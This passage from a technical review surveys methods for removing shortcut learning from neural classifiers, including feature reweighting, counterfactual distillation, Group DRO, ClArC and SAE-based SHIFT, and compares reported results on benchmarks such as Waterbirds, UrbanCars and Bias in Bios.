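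These networks had an advantage because they were pretrained on ImageNet and had probably already learned a lot about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, which joined an easy digit (the shortcut) to a harder picture (the core feature). When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. With a new last layer, they could still classify the harder picture accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing. If it showed a car or truck, this worked only when the digit didn't match the label in some of the training images, though 1% of them was enough.

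DFR depends on what the earlier layers have learned. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified 21.4% of pictures by shape rather than texture. Retraining only its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Training the whole network also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 60.3%.

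DFR takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for a dataset the size of ImageNet. The main work is labelling the groups in the balanced set. That set should consist of examples the network has not trained on, probably because the network has memorised the exceptions it has seen. The smallest group limits the size of the set. Delzer and Bender studied collections of 1,000 images in which the smallest group had eight training images and two validation images, too few to represent the variety within a group.

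### Finding the exceptions by blurring images

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposed a way to rebalance training data without group labels. The idea is that a fully trained network classifies ordinary images with one shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but memorises the exceptions one by one. A small change to an image should therefore flip a memorised answer more often than one based on the shared rule.

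Kumar trained a network on Waterbirds until it converged, blurred every training image by the same amount and flagged each image whose predicted class changed. The blur removed fine detail but kept coarse shapes and colours. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images, gave the four resulting groups equal weight and retrained the network from its original starting point. The last three columns of the table give test accuracy.

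| Group | Training images | Flagged | Standard training | Balanced by flags | Balanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for balancing by the true groups. The blur found 70.4% of the exceptions, but only 36.6% of the flagged images were exceptions. Kumar argues that these false alarms do little harm because they only give some ordinary images extra weight, but the group counts suggest otherwise. About two-thirds of the flagged landbirds were on land, so landbirds on water rose from about 4% of the training sample to only 9%, compared with 25% if the true groups had been balanced.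 Their accuracy improved by 3 percentage points instead of 12.

The evidence comes from one training run on one dataset, with one amount of blur. The starting accuracy on the worst group was also low compared with the 74.9% reached by the standard network of Kirichenko and colleagues. The method assumes that the rule the network applies to most images is the wrong one. A network may also memorise mislabelled images, and flagging those would give more weight to errors. The flags don't show what the shortcut is, so a developer still has to look at the flagged images before retraining.

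### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

If the data contain almost no exceptions, developers can make some. A counterfactual is an edited copy of an input that changes the model's prediction while altering as little else as possible. It serves as an explanation, because the edit shows what the model responds to, and it can also become a new training example. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses it for both purposes. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

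1. Take a trained classifier, called the student, and a training image. Choose a class other than the image's true one as the target.
2. Use an image generator to change the image slightly until the student predicts the target class.
3. Show both versions to a teacher, such as a human expert, who judges whether the object's true class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label. If it has, discard the edited image.
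5. Retrain the student on the enlarged dataset and repeat.

Suppose the student relies on backgrounds and the image shows a cow on grass. The easiest way to change the student's prediction to "camel" is to turn the grass into sand. The teacher still labels the edited image a cow, so it is added to the training data as a cow on sand. If this happened for all 475 images of cows on grass, the number of images of cows on sand would rise from 25 to 500.

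The original version, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), also kept the images whose true class had changed and gave them the new label. Delzer and Bender explain that it is better to discard these images because they usually fall into groups that are already large, so adding them would worsen the imbalance. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also discards them, but uses a different image generator.

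CFKD doesn't require developers to label groups or name the shortcut, and it can add examples to a group that had none. To decide when to stop, developers generate counterfactuals from validation images and measure how often the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This rate, which Bender and colleagues call feedback accuracy, should rise as the student comes to rely on the core feature.

One of the five datasets consisted of microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries, and the student had to tell growing follicles from ones that had not started to grow. The correct criterion is the arrangement of certain cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the student used size. CFKD raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 65.9% to 83.9%. After the repair, the generator could no longer change the student's answer by resizing the follicle and had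 to alter the cells instead.

The repair depends on both the teacher and the generator. In a test on simple synthetic images, a teacher that answered at random left the student no more accurate than chance. On tissue images in which the hospital of origin correlated with cancer, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with the researchers' preferred generator, but none of three older generators improved it.

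In most of these experiments, the teacher was another model, trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such a model could use it instead of the student. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the synthetic images, for a single round, so there is little evidence about how well CFKD works with people. CFKD also takes more work when a task has many classes, because each pair of classes needs separate edits.

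### Chest X-rays and tests at outside hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Heatmaps helped to expose the shortcut. The study set out to measure how well such networks perform at other hospitals, not to repair the data.

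In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) did repair the training data, retrain and test on scans from outside hospitals, though for a different shortcut. They suspected that X-ray models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every other illness. To test this, they built an image editor that adds one chosen finding, such as a lung mass, to a real scan. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited scans realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared reliably when requested (in 89% to 99% of cases), and the researchers used only those six to test the models.

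Cooke and colleagues tested four existing models, and all four changed their predictions for findings that the edit was not meant to add. Even in the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. This was partly because the editor often enlarged the heart when asked for something else. To account for this when labelling edited scans for training, Cooke and colleagues labelled each unrequested finding with the rate at which the two readers had seen it in scans with the same edit, rather than marking it as absent.

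They then trained a new model on 65,315 real scans and 136,000 synthetic ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a scan with a finding higher than one without it. In internal tests, the new model's AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of an existing model trained only on real scans from the same source. In tests on scans from outside hospitals, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six findings.

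This is direct evidence that a data repair can carry over to new hospitals, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the shortcut, because the new model also had far more training images. Models trained on much larger collections of real scans still did better on outside scans. After the repair, the model still predicted pneumonia too often on scans with an added mass. It also tended to miss one finding when another was present, because each edit had added only one finding.

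### When edited text fails to help

For text, people can write the edited copies themselves. Workers usually change as few words as possible to make a different label correct. Unlike CFKD, which changes the shortcut and keeps the label, these edits change the core feature and leave everything else alone, including any spurious feature. The spurious feature then appears equally often with both labels.

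*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows with a simple linear model that counterfactual augmentation works only if the edits cover all the core features. Suppose workers always turn an implication into a contradiction by changing the verb, for example from "two children are eating" to "two children are drinking". Every other word, including "two", then appears with both labels, just as a spurious feature would. The classifier learns to look only at verbs and misses the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

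Joshi and He calculated how much coverage the edits need. Let s be the share of the core features' signal that the edits change, measured by the squared distance between the class averages. If the core and spurious features are equally strong overall, training on the edited data gives a larger error than training on the original data whenever

s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77.

In this simplified setting, edits that cover half of the signal are worse than none.

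Experiments with real text showed the same problem. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs, half of them original and half edited only by inserting words. On test pairs edited in the same way, this model scored 79.3%, while a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs scored 74.9%. On pairs edited by adding or removing a negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second 69.3%. More varied edits improved accuracy on a different collection of sentence pairs without changing the total number of training examples.

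The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Workers often used "no" or "not" when writing contradictions, so these words became better predictors of contradiction in the edited data than in the original. On test pairs with a misleading negation word, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on edited data.

Edited data helped performance on the different collection only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more data, the same number of ordinary examples worked better. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data. Since workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, it concludes that paying them for such edits has no obvious value for training data. Edits by experts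 who target a known shortcut may be more useful, and researchers have used them successfully to build test sets.

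## Changing the training objective or the model's internal features

Developers can also repair a model without editing its training data. They can add a term to the training objective that penalises the model for using the shortcut, or find the shortcut in the model's activations and remove it. Either way, they have to supply information that the labels lack, such as which part of a picture is irrelevant or which activations represent a watermark.

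### Penalising the use of marked regions

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) made the attribution map part of training. A person marks the irrelevant parts of each training picture, and training then minimises

L = L_pred + λ Σₚ (Aₚ · gₚ)²

L_pred is the ordinary loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. Aₚ is 1 if the person marked pixel p as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only marked pixels add to the penalty. The attribution score gₚ is a gradient, which measures how much the network's output changes when pixel p changes slightly. Squaring it penalises positive and negative influence alike. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network keeps the shortcut if λ is too small and may lose accuracy on the task if λ is too large.

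For the horse pictures, a developer would mark the corner that contains the copyright tag. The tag would stay in the picture, but any influence it had on the model's answer would raise the loss.

*Interpretations are useful* (2019) puts the same idea in a more general form, L = L_pred + λ L_expl, where L_expl measures how far the network's explanation is from one that the user supplies. In one test case, a standard collection of skin lesion images, colourful band-aids appear next to many benign lesions but no malignant ones. A network can therefore learn that a band-aid means "benign", which is dangerous if a patient with cancer wears one. To prevent this, the user specifies that the band-aid should contribute nothing to the prediction. The method computes its explanations by contextual decomposition, which can score groups of features as well as single ones. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning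 models with reality checks* (2021) points out that the penalty can therefore also apply to interactions between features.

A region penalty works only when the shortcut occupies a particular part of the picture. Nobody can outline the colour cast that a hospital's equipment gives to a whole picture, or the size of a follicle. A low penalty also doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the marked region, because a network's maps need not reflect how it makes its predictions. Anders and colleagues make this objection to all such penalties. Gradients are particularly weak evidence because they measure only the effect of small changes. If a network responded to the presence of a band-aid but not to slight changes in its colour, the gradients could be close to zero. Developers should therefore repeat the editing test after the repair, for example by pasting band-aids onto pictures of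 malignant lesions and counting how many predictions change.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) changes the objective without using explanations, and researchers often use it as a baseline for other repairs. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and their other datasets. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

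minimise max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In the cow and camel collection, this objective favours the shape rule, because the background rule gets every exception wrong.

Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable. Delzer and Bender describe the usual algorithm, which trains on all groups and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. This alone does not stop a large network from memorising the exceptions, so developers also penalise large weights and stop training early. They can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they choose. For groups of 475 and 25 images, this adds about 0.05C and 0.2C, so the smaller group gets more priority. Group DRO requires a group label for every training and validation example.

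### Class Artifact Compensation

A shortcut with no fixed location may still correspond to a direction in the network's activations. Anders and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which uses this direction to repair the model. They collect images with and without the artefact and fit a concept vector v that separates the two sets at a chosen layer. SpRAy's groups of similar heatmaps can supply the two sets. All the images should come from one class, because a vector fitted to tagged horses and untagged cars would also capture the difference between horses and cars.

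In projective ClArC, the developer inserts a step after the chosen layer that removes the artefact from every activation a:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

I is the identity matrix, v has length 1, and z is the average activation of the images without the artefact. The first term removes the part of the activation along v, and the second replaces it with the corresponding part of z. Suppose v points along the first of two coordinates and the clean average there is 1. A tagged image with activation (6, 3) then becomes (1, 3), and an untagged one at (1.2, 4) becomes (1, 4). The activations passed to the later layers no longer show which image had the tag. This version needs no retraining if the artefact appears in only one class.

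Augmentative ClArC instead adds the artefact to images of every class. It can use the same formula with z set to the average of the images that contain the artefact. The original network would then tend to classify every image as a horse, so the developer continues training the later layers until they rely on other features. The earlier layers have to stay fixed, or the network could start to encode the artefact in a new direction.

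A later version, right-reason ClArC, penalises the network's sensitivity to the artefact, much as *Right for the Right Reasons* does for regions:

L = L_pred + λ (∇ₐf(a) · v)²

The term in brackets is the change in the output f when the activation moves slightly along v. Developers can turn the penalty off for selected classes, which helps when a concept is a shortcut for one class but a core feature of another. For example, sand would be a shortcut for "camel" but a core feature of "beach". A projection would remove sand for both classes.

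Anders and colleagues tested augmentative ClArC on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained one network further with the artefact added to half of the activations, and gave a comparison network the same extra training without the artefact. When they then added the artefact vector to every validation image, the repaired network was far more accurate than the comparison network. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary images. The best layer for the repair depended on the artefact. A jigsaw pattern printed over pictures was easiest to remove at the input, whereas removing the mannequin heads that often appear with stoles required a deep layer.

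The researchers tested the projective version on a skin-lesion network that was 82% accurate. Adding the band-aid vector at a deep layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and the projection restored it to 0.96. This is weak evidence because they added and removed the artefact with the same vector, so they also compared heatmaps of real pictures with band-aids before and after the projection. At the deep layer, the projection reduced the band-aid's influence and increased the lesion's. At a middle layer, it sometimes reduced the lesion's influence too.

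### When the artefact overlaps a core feature

Projective ClArC assumes that the network encodes every other concept at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose the core feature has a direction u, also of length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between u and v. The projection turns u into u − cv, which has length √(1 − c²). If c is 0.6, 80% of the core feature's signal remains, and if c is 0.9, only 44% does. Later layers that still read the signal along u receive only 1 − c² of it, which is 64% or 19%. Retraining those layers can recover part of the difference, unless u and v coincide, in which case the projection removes the whole signal.

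Anders and colleagues tried to remove a shortcut from a network that classified photographs of faces as male or female with 94% accuracy. The network relied on shirt collars, which were common in the pictures of men and rare in those of women. The researchers fitted a vector to pictures of men with and without collars, but it also captured uncovered ears, which often appeared in the same pictures. After they added the vector and projected it out again, the average probability of "female" should have returned to 0.49 but rose to 0.60. In pictures of women with collars, the projection did not reliably reduce the collar's influence and mostly affected the eyes and hairline.

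The projection changed a larger share of the network's wrong answers to right than of its right answers to wrong. Overall accuracy still fell because the network had many more right answers than wrong ones. Accuracy for each group can show whether a repair removed the shortcut or damaged the core feature, but average accuracy alone can't, because some loss is expected on test pictures that contain the same correlation.

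The same trade-off appears in text classifiers. *Bias in Bios* (2019) introduced a collection of short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) used it to test INLP, which repeatedly fits a linear classifier for gender and projects out the direction it finds. INLP greatly reduced the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession. But it also made the activations significantly less useful for predicting profession, as one would expect if the directions for gender and profession overlap.

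### SHIFT: removing irrelevant features from a text classifier

*Bias in Bios* contains about 400,000 biographies covering 28 professions. Gender can still be detected after names, pronouns and other explicit gender words are removed. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a simple classifier that used only which words occurred identified gender in 65.5% of cases, and a neural network did so in 68.2%.

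*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, short for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming, which removes the shortcut from the model instead. It uses sparse autoencoders, whose features a person can often interpret:

1. Train a classifier that predicts profession from a language model's activations.
2. Rank the SAE features by how much each one affects the classifier's answer.
3. Have a person look at the text that activates each of the top features and judge whether the feature is relevant to profession.
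4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If desired, retrain the classifier on the features that remain.

In the standard experiment, the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so the labels cannot show whether the classifier should use gender or profession, and there are no exceptions to reweight. The person has to supply that information by judgement. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession, so a classifier that used only gender would be right half the time.

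Some of the features that most affected the classifier responded to medical or academic terms, and a person would keep those features. Others responded to "he" or to female names. The same procedure did not work with individual neurons, because nobody could tell from the text that activated them whether they represented gender or profession.

This is a harsh test, since real biographies contain many profession-specific words. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) uses the same collection to test invariant risk minimization, and describes flipping a quarter of the training labels so that gender could rival those words as a predictor of the label.

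*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the SHIFT experiment and found that removing the features accounted for most of the improvement. SAEs specialised for the subject matter raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7% over a general-purpose SAE. Features in that comparison were chosen by their measured effect on balanced data, not by human judgement. The result therefore shows that the SAEs had separated gender from profession to a useful degree, but not that a person could have found the right features unaided.

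SHIFT still requires human work for each classifier. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different way to rank the features, using a classifier that depends on only a few of them, but a person still picks out the gender-related ones.

### A benchmark built on SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well an SAE separates concepts. They ranked features by

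(d · P) × (mean activation in one class − mean activation in the other)

where d is the direction in which the feature changes the model's activations and P holds the classifier's weights. A feature scores highly if it strongly affects the classifier's answer and is much more active in one class than in the other. In the biased biographies, a feature for "she" would meet both conditions.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the person's place. For each feature, it read the five passages that activated the feature most and the five words the feature made most likely, then rated how closely the feature related to each concept. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The benchmark then removes the features judged unrelated to the task and computes

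score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

The best possible accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If removal raised accuracy from 60% to 81% and the best possible accuracy was 95%, the score would be (81 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 21/35, or 0.6.

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, removing up to 50 features from each. Two newer designs did better than the standard one, and worked best with roughly 20 to 100 features active at a time. A single newer SAE was enough for a good result, whereas the original SHIFT experiment used standard SAEs at many places in the model. The language model's judgements made little difference to how the SAEs compared, as scores with and without them had a correlation of 0.81. Researchers can therefore skip the judgements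 for a quick comparison, but a developer who doesn't know the shortcut still needs someone to interpret the features.

### How SAE features fail on new data

Later scores on this kind of benchmark are modest. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. They also tried replacing 30% of the words and word pieces in the SAE's training text with "..." to break up frequent combinations. The table gives the scores for removing spurious correlations as percentages, where 100 means the best possible accuracy.

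| Features active at a time | Pythia, normal | Pythia, masked text | Gemma, normal | Gemma, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| 40 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| 80 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| 160 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 28.5 | 32.8 |

The best SAE closed only about a third of the gap. Masking helped most when many features were active, but it slightly lowered the score in three of the eight comparisons.

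One likely cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. An SAE might have a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on short ones, because another feature covers those. The SAE can then represent the text with fewer active features. A feature for women could have the same gap if another feature represented female nurses. Removing only the general feature would leave some gender information behind, and removing both would also delete information about nursing.

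SAE features also generalize poorly to new kinds of data. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data and found that probes trained on SAE features did worse than probes trained directly on the model's activations. Masking improved the SAE probes by 1.5% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma but did not close the gap. A repair could therefore fail if a feature that identifies gender in one set of biographies does not identify it in another.

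In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in an SAE trained on chat conversations. The feature did not generalise when the same language model read ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues warn that a feature linking gender and profession could fail in the same way. If the SAE learned from text in which the two almost always matched, the feature might have a different role in text where they didn't. Developers can reduce this risk by training the SAE on varied text and testing the repaired classifier on biographies from another source.

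### Five repairs compared on scarce data

Studies that introduce a repair usually choose their own datasets and comparisons, so their results are hard to rank. Delzer and Bender tested five repairs on the same biased networks. They chose difficult conditions common in medicine, with little data and very few exceptions to the shortcut. The two repairs that change the data were deep feature reweighting and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds edited images that a teacher has checked. The other three were Group DRO, projective ClArC and right-reason ClArC.

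| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling (celebrity faces) | Whether the person is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond (celebrity faces) | Whether the hair is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Signs of breast cancer | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles (rat ovaries) | Arrangement of cells | Size of the follicle |

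They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, each with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had the usual shortcut value, giving groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two shortcut values and 98% of the other class had the same value, giving groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so each group of 10 had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, with 1,507 images and 93 training images in the smallest group.

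The networks were small and started from random weights. Before repair, their worst-group accuracy on test images ranged from 1.0% to 48.1%, even though most classified every training image correctly. The next table shows average accuracy over the four groups when the researchers supplied the true group labels, which CFKD does not use.

| Dataset | Before repair | CFKD | Right-reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
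|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
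| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The three repairs based on explanations did better on average than the other two. CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and was the only repair that helped much when the shortcut was gender. On the asymmetric Smiling data, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 84.4%. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, it left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers looked at the edited tissue images and could not work out why.

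Several features of the study favoured CFKD. The teacher in CFKD was again a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information that the other repairs lacked. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so this is not a fully independent test of it. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse training images, against its developers' advice. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers applied it to networks that had already memorised the exceptions instead of training with it from the start.

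The ranking is therefore most informative for developers who have a biased network, no spare data and only a handful of exceptions. The differences were smaller where exceptions were more common. On Follicles, deep feature reweighting came within 1.2 percentage points of CFKD, but the smallest group in that test set had only about a dozen images, so that gap could be due to chance.

### Unreliable group labels and model selection

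Delzer and Bender also repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy, since most developers don't have true ones. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Its labels were almost perfect for Squares, but it failed completely when the shortcut was gender. On the symmetric Smiling data, it assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there.

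Automatic clustering of the heatmaps almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, but a developer with a new dataset would not. Sometimes SpRAy found a different pattern, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images or the background colour behind the faces. Those patterns may also have been shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check them against.

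With SpRAy's labels, right-reason ClArC's score fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric Smiling data and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, where it was worse than no repair. Projective ClArC improved the network in all five cases, even with poor labels.

The larger problem was choosing between versions of a repaired network. Right-reason ClArC has many settings, including the layer, the type of concept vector and the weight λ, and small changes to them can greatly affect the result. Delzer and Bender chose the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has two images, classifying one of them differently changes the four-group average by 12.5 percentage points. A search over many settings can easily find a version that gets both images right by luck.

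This happened with projective ClArC on the asymmetric Blond data, where repairing the first layer scored best on the validation images but repairing the sixth scored best on the test images. On Follicles, the chosen version scored 76.6% on the test images, while one that differed only in how the researchers computed the concept vector scored 81.1%. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting have fewer settings, so there are fewer chances to pick a version that scored well by luck. The study used one network design and one intended shortcut per dataset, and every task had only two classes.

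### Choosing a repair

The number of exceptions is the best guide to which repair to try first. If the smallest group has about a hundred or more labelled examples that the network has not trained on, deep feature reweighting is a sensible start because it is fast and has few settings. If the last layer can't recover the core feature, the developer can retrain the whole network with balanced groups or Group DRO, provided all training examples have group labels.

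Projective ClArC is a reasonable first attempt when only a few exceptions are available and the artefact is simple, such as a watermark. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, computing the vector took seconds and the extra training usually took one or two minutes. The developer should check that accuracy on images without the artefact has not fallen, since a fall suggests that the vector overlaps a core feature. Right-reason ClArC can achieve more, but it is a poor choice without enough validation exceptions to tune it.

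CFKD suits image tasks in which the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut, or the shortcut is a complex feature such as gender. It takes the most work of the five methods, because the developer has to train an image generator and produce several edits of each image. In a specialised field such as pathology, an expert should inspect a sample of the edits before anyone retrains the network.

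A region penalty is useful when people can mark the shortcut in the training images but not in later ones. For example, a researcher can outline every band-aid in a training set, but a clinic is unlikely to do so for each new patient. If the artefact always appears in the same corner, cropping that corner from every image is simpler.

For text classifiers, SHIFT is most useful when the shortcut and the label always occur together in the training data and a person can recognise the irrelevant features. Since SAEs often don't fully separate concepts, the developer should collect examples that break the correlation, even if there are too few for training. If gender labels exist, a linear projection fitted to them is a useful comparison.

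If exceptions are scarce, a developer should set some aside for testing before using any for the repair. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 80%, an estimate from two examples has a standard error of 28 percentage points. With 100 examples, the standard error falls to 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish most of the successful repairs in the comparison from no repair.

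## Whether removing one shortcut strengthens another

Most repair experiments use datasets with a single planted shortcut, but ordinary photographs contain many cues that predict the label. A repair that removes one cue can make a model less accurate on images where another cue is misleading. Researchers call this the Whac-A-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole seems to make another pop up.

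### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to measure the effect. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys and beside objects like fire hydrants, and country cars in places like forest roads and beside objects like cows.

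The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of each other. Only the background conflicts with the label in 4.75% of the images, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%, or 20 images.

A network with standard training scored 97.6% on images mixed in these proportions. The table compares it with several repairs. The last three columns show, in percentage points, how much accuracy in each exceptional group differs from accuracy on the ordinary mix.

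| Repair | Shortcut labels used | Ordinary mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Equal group sizes | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
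| Equal group sizes | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Every repair that used labels for only one shortcut narrowed that shortcut's gap and widened the other's. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, widened the other gap the least but also narrowed the targeted gap the least. With labels for both shortcuts, Group DRO narrowed all three gaps but lost 6 points on the ordinary mix.

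In all six single-label rows, the gap also narrowed for images on which both shortcuts misled the model. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects those images, so it would have shown an improvement but not the damage elsewhere. Li and colleagues therefore report the three gaps separately.

EIIL infers groups from the behaviour of a briefly trained network instead of using group labels, but it also narrowed the gap for one shortcut while widening it for the other. Which gap it narrowed depended on whether that network had made one or two passes through the data. After one pass, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. EIIL therefore mostly reduced reliance on the background, narrowing its gap to 4.2 points while the object's gap grew to 24.7. After two passes, the answers matched both shortcuts about equally often, in roughly 71% of images,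 and EIIL narrowed the object's gap to 6.8 points while widening the background's to 21.5.

### The watermark on cartons

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified only 48% of those cartons correctly, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall.

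When the researchers put a transparent watermark on every validation image, ResNet-50's accuracy over all thousand classes fell by 26.7 percentage points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average fall across the models they tested was 10.7 points. Larger models and models with more training data generally did better, but the watermark affected all of them. CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, still became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons, and the researchers found watermarked cartons in one of the datasets used to train such models.

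When the last layer of a ResNet-50 was retrained on pictures with altered textures to reduce its reliance on texture, the drop in accuracy on pictures with unusual textures shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. Altering backgrounds increased the boost by the same amount. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a six-point increase amounts to three pictures. The evidence for a Whac-A-Mole effect is much weaker here than in UrbanCars.

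Li and colleagues proposed a repair for several known shortcuts at once. They train a separate last layer on each type of edited image. They also train a classifier to estimate which type of change a new image contains, and use its estimates to weight the layers. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the ordinary mix. To use the method, a developer has to know every shortcut and have a way to edit images for each one.

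### The margin rule

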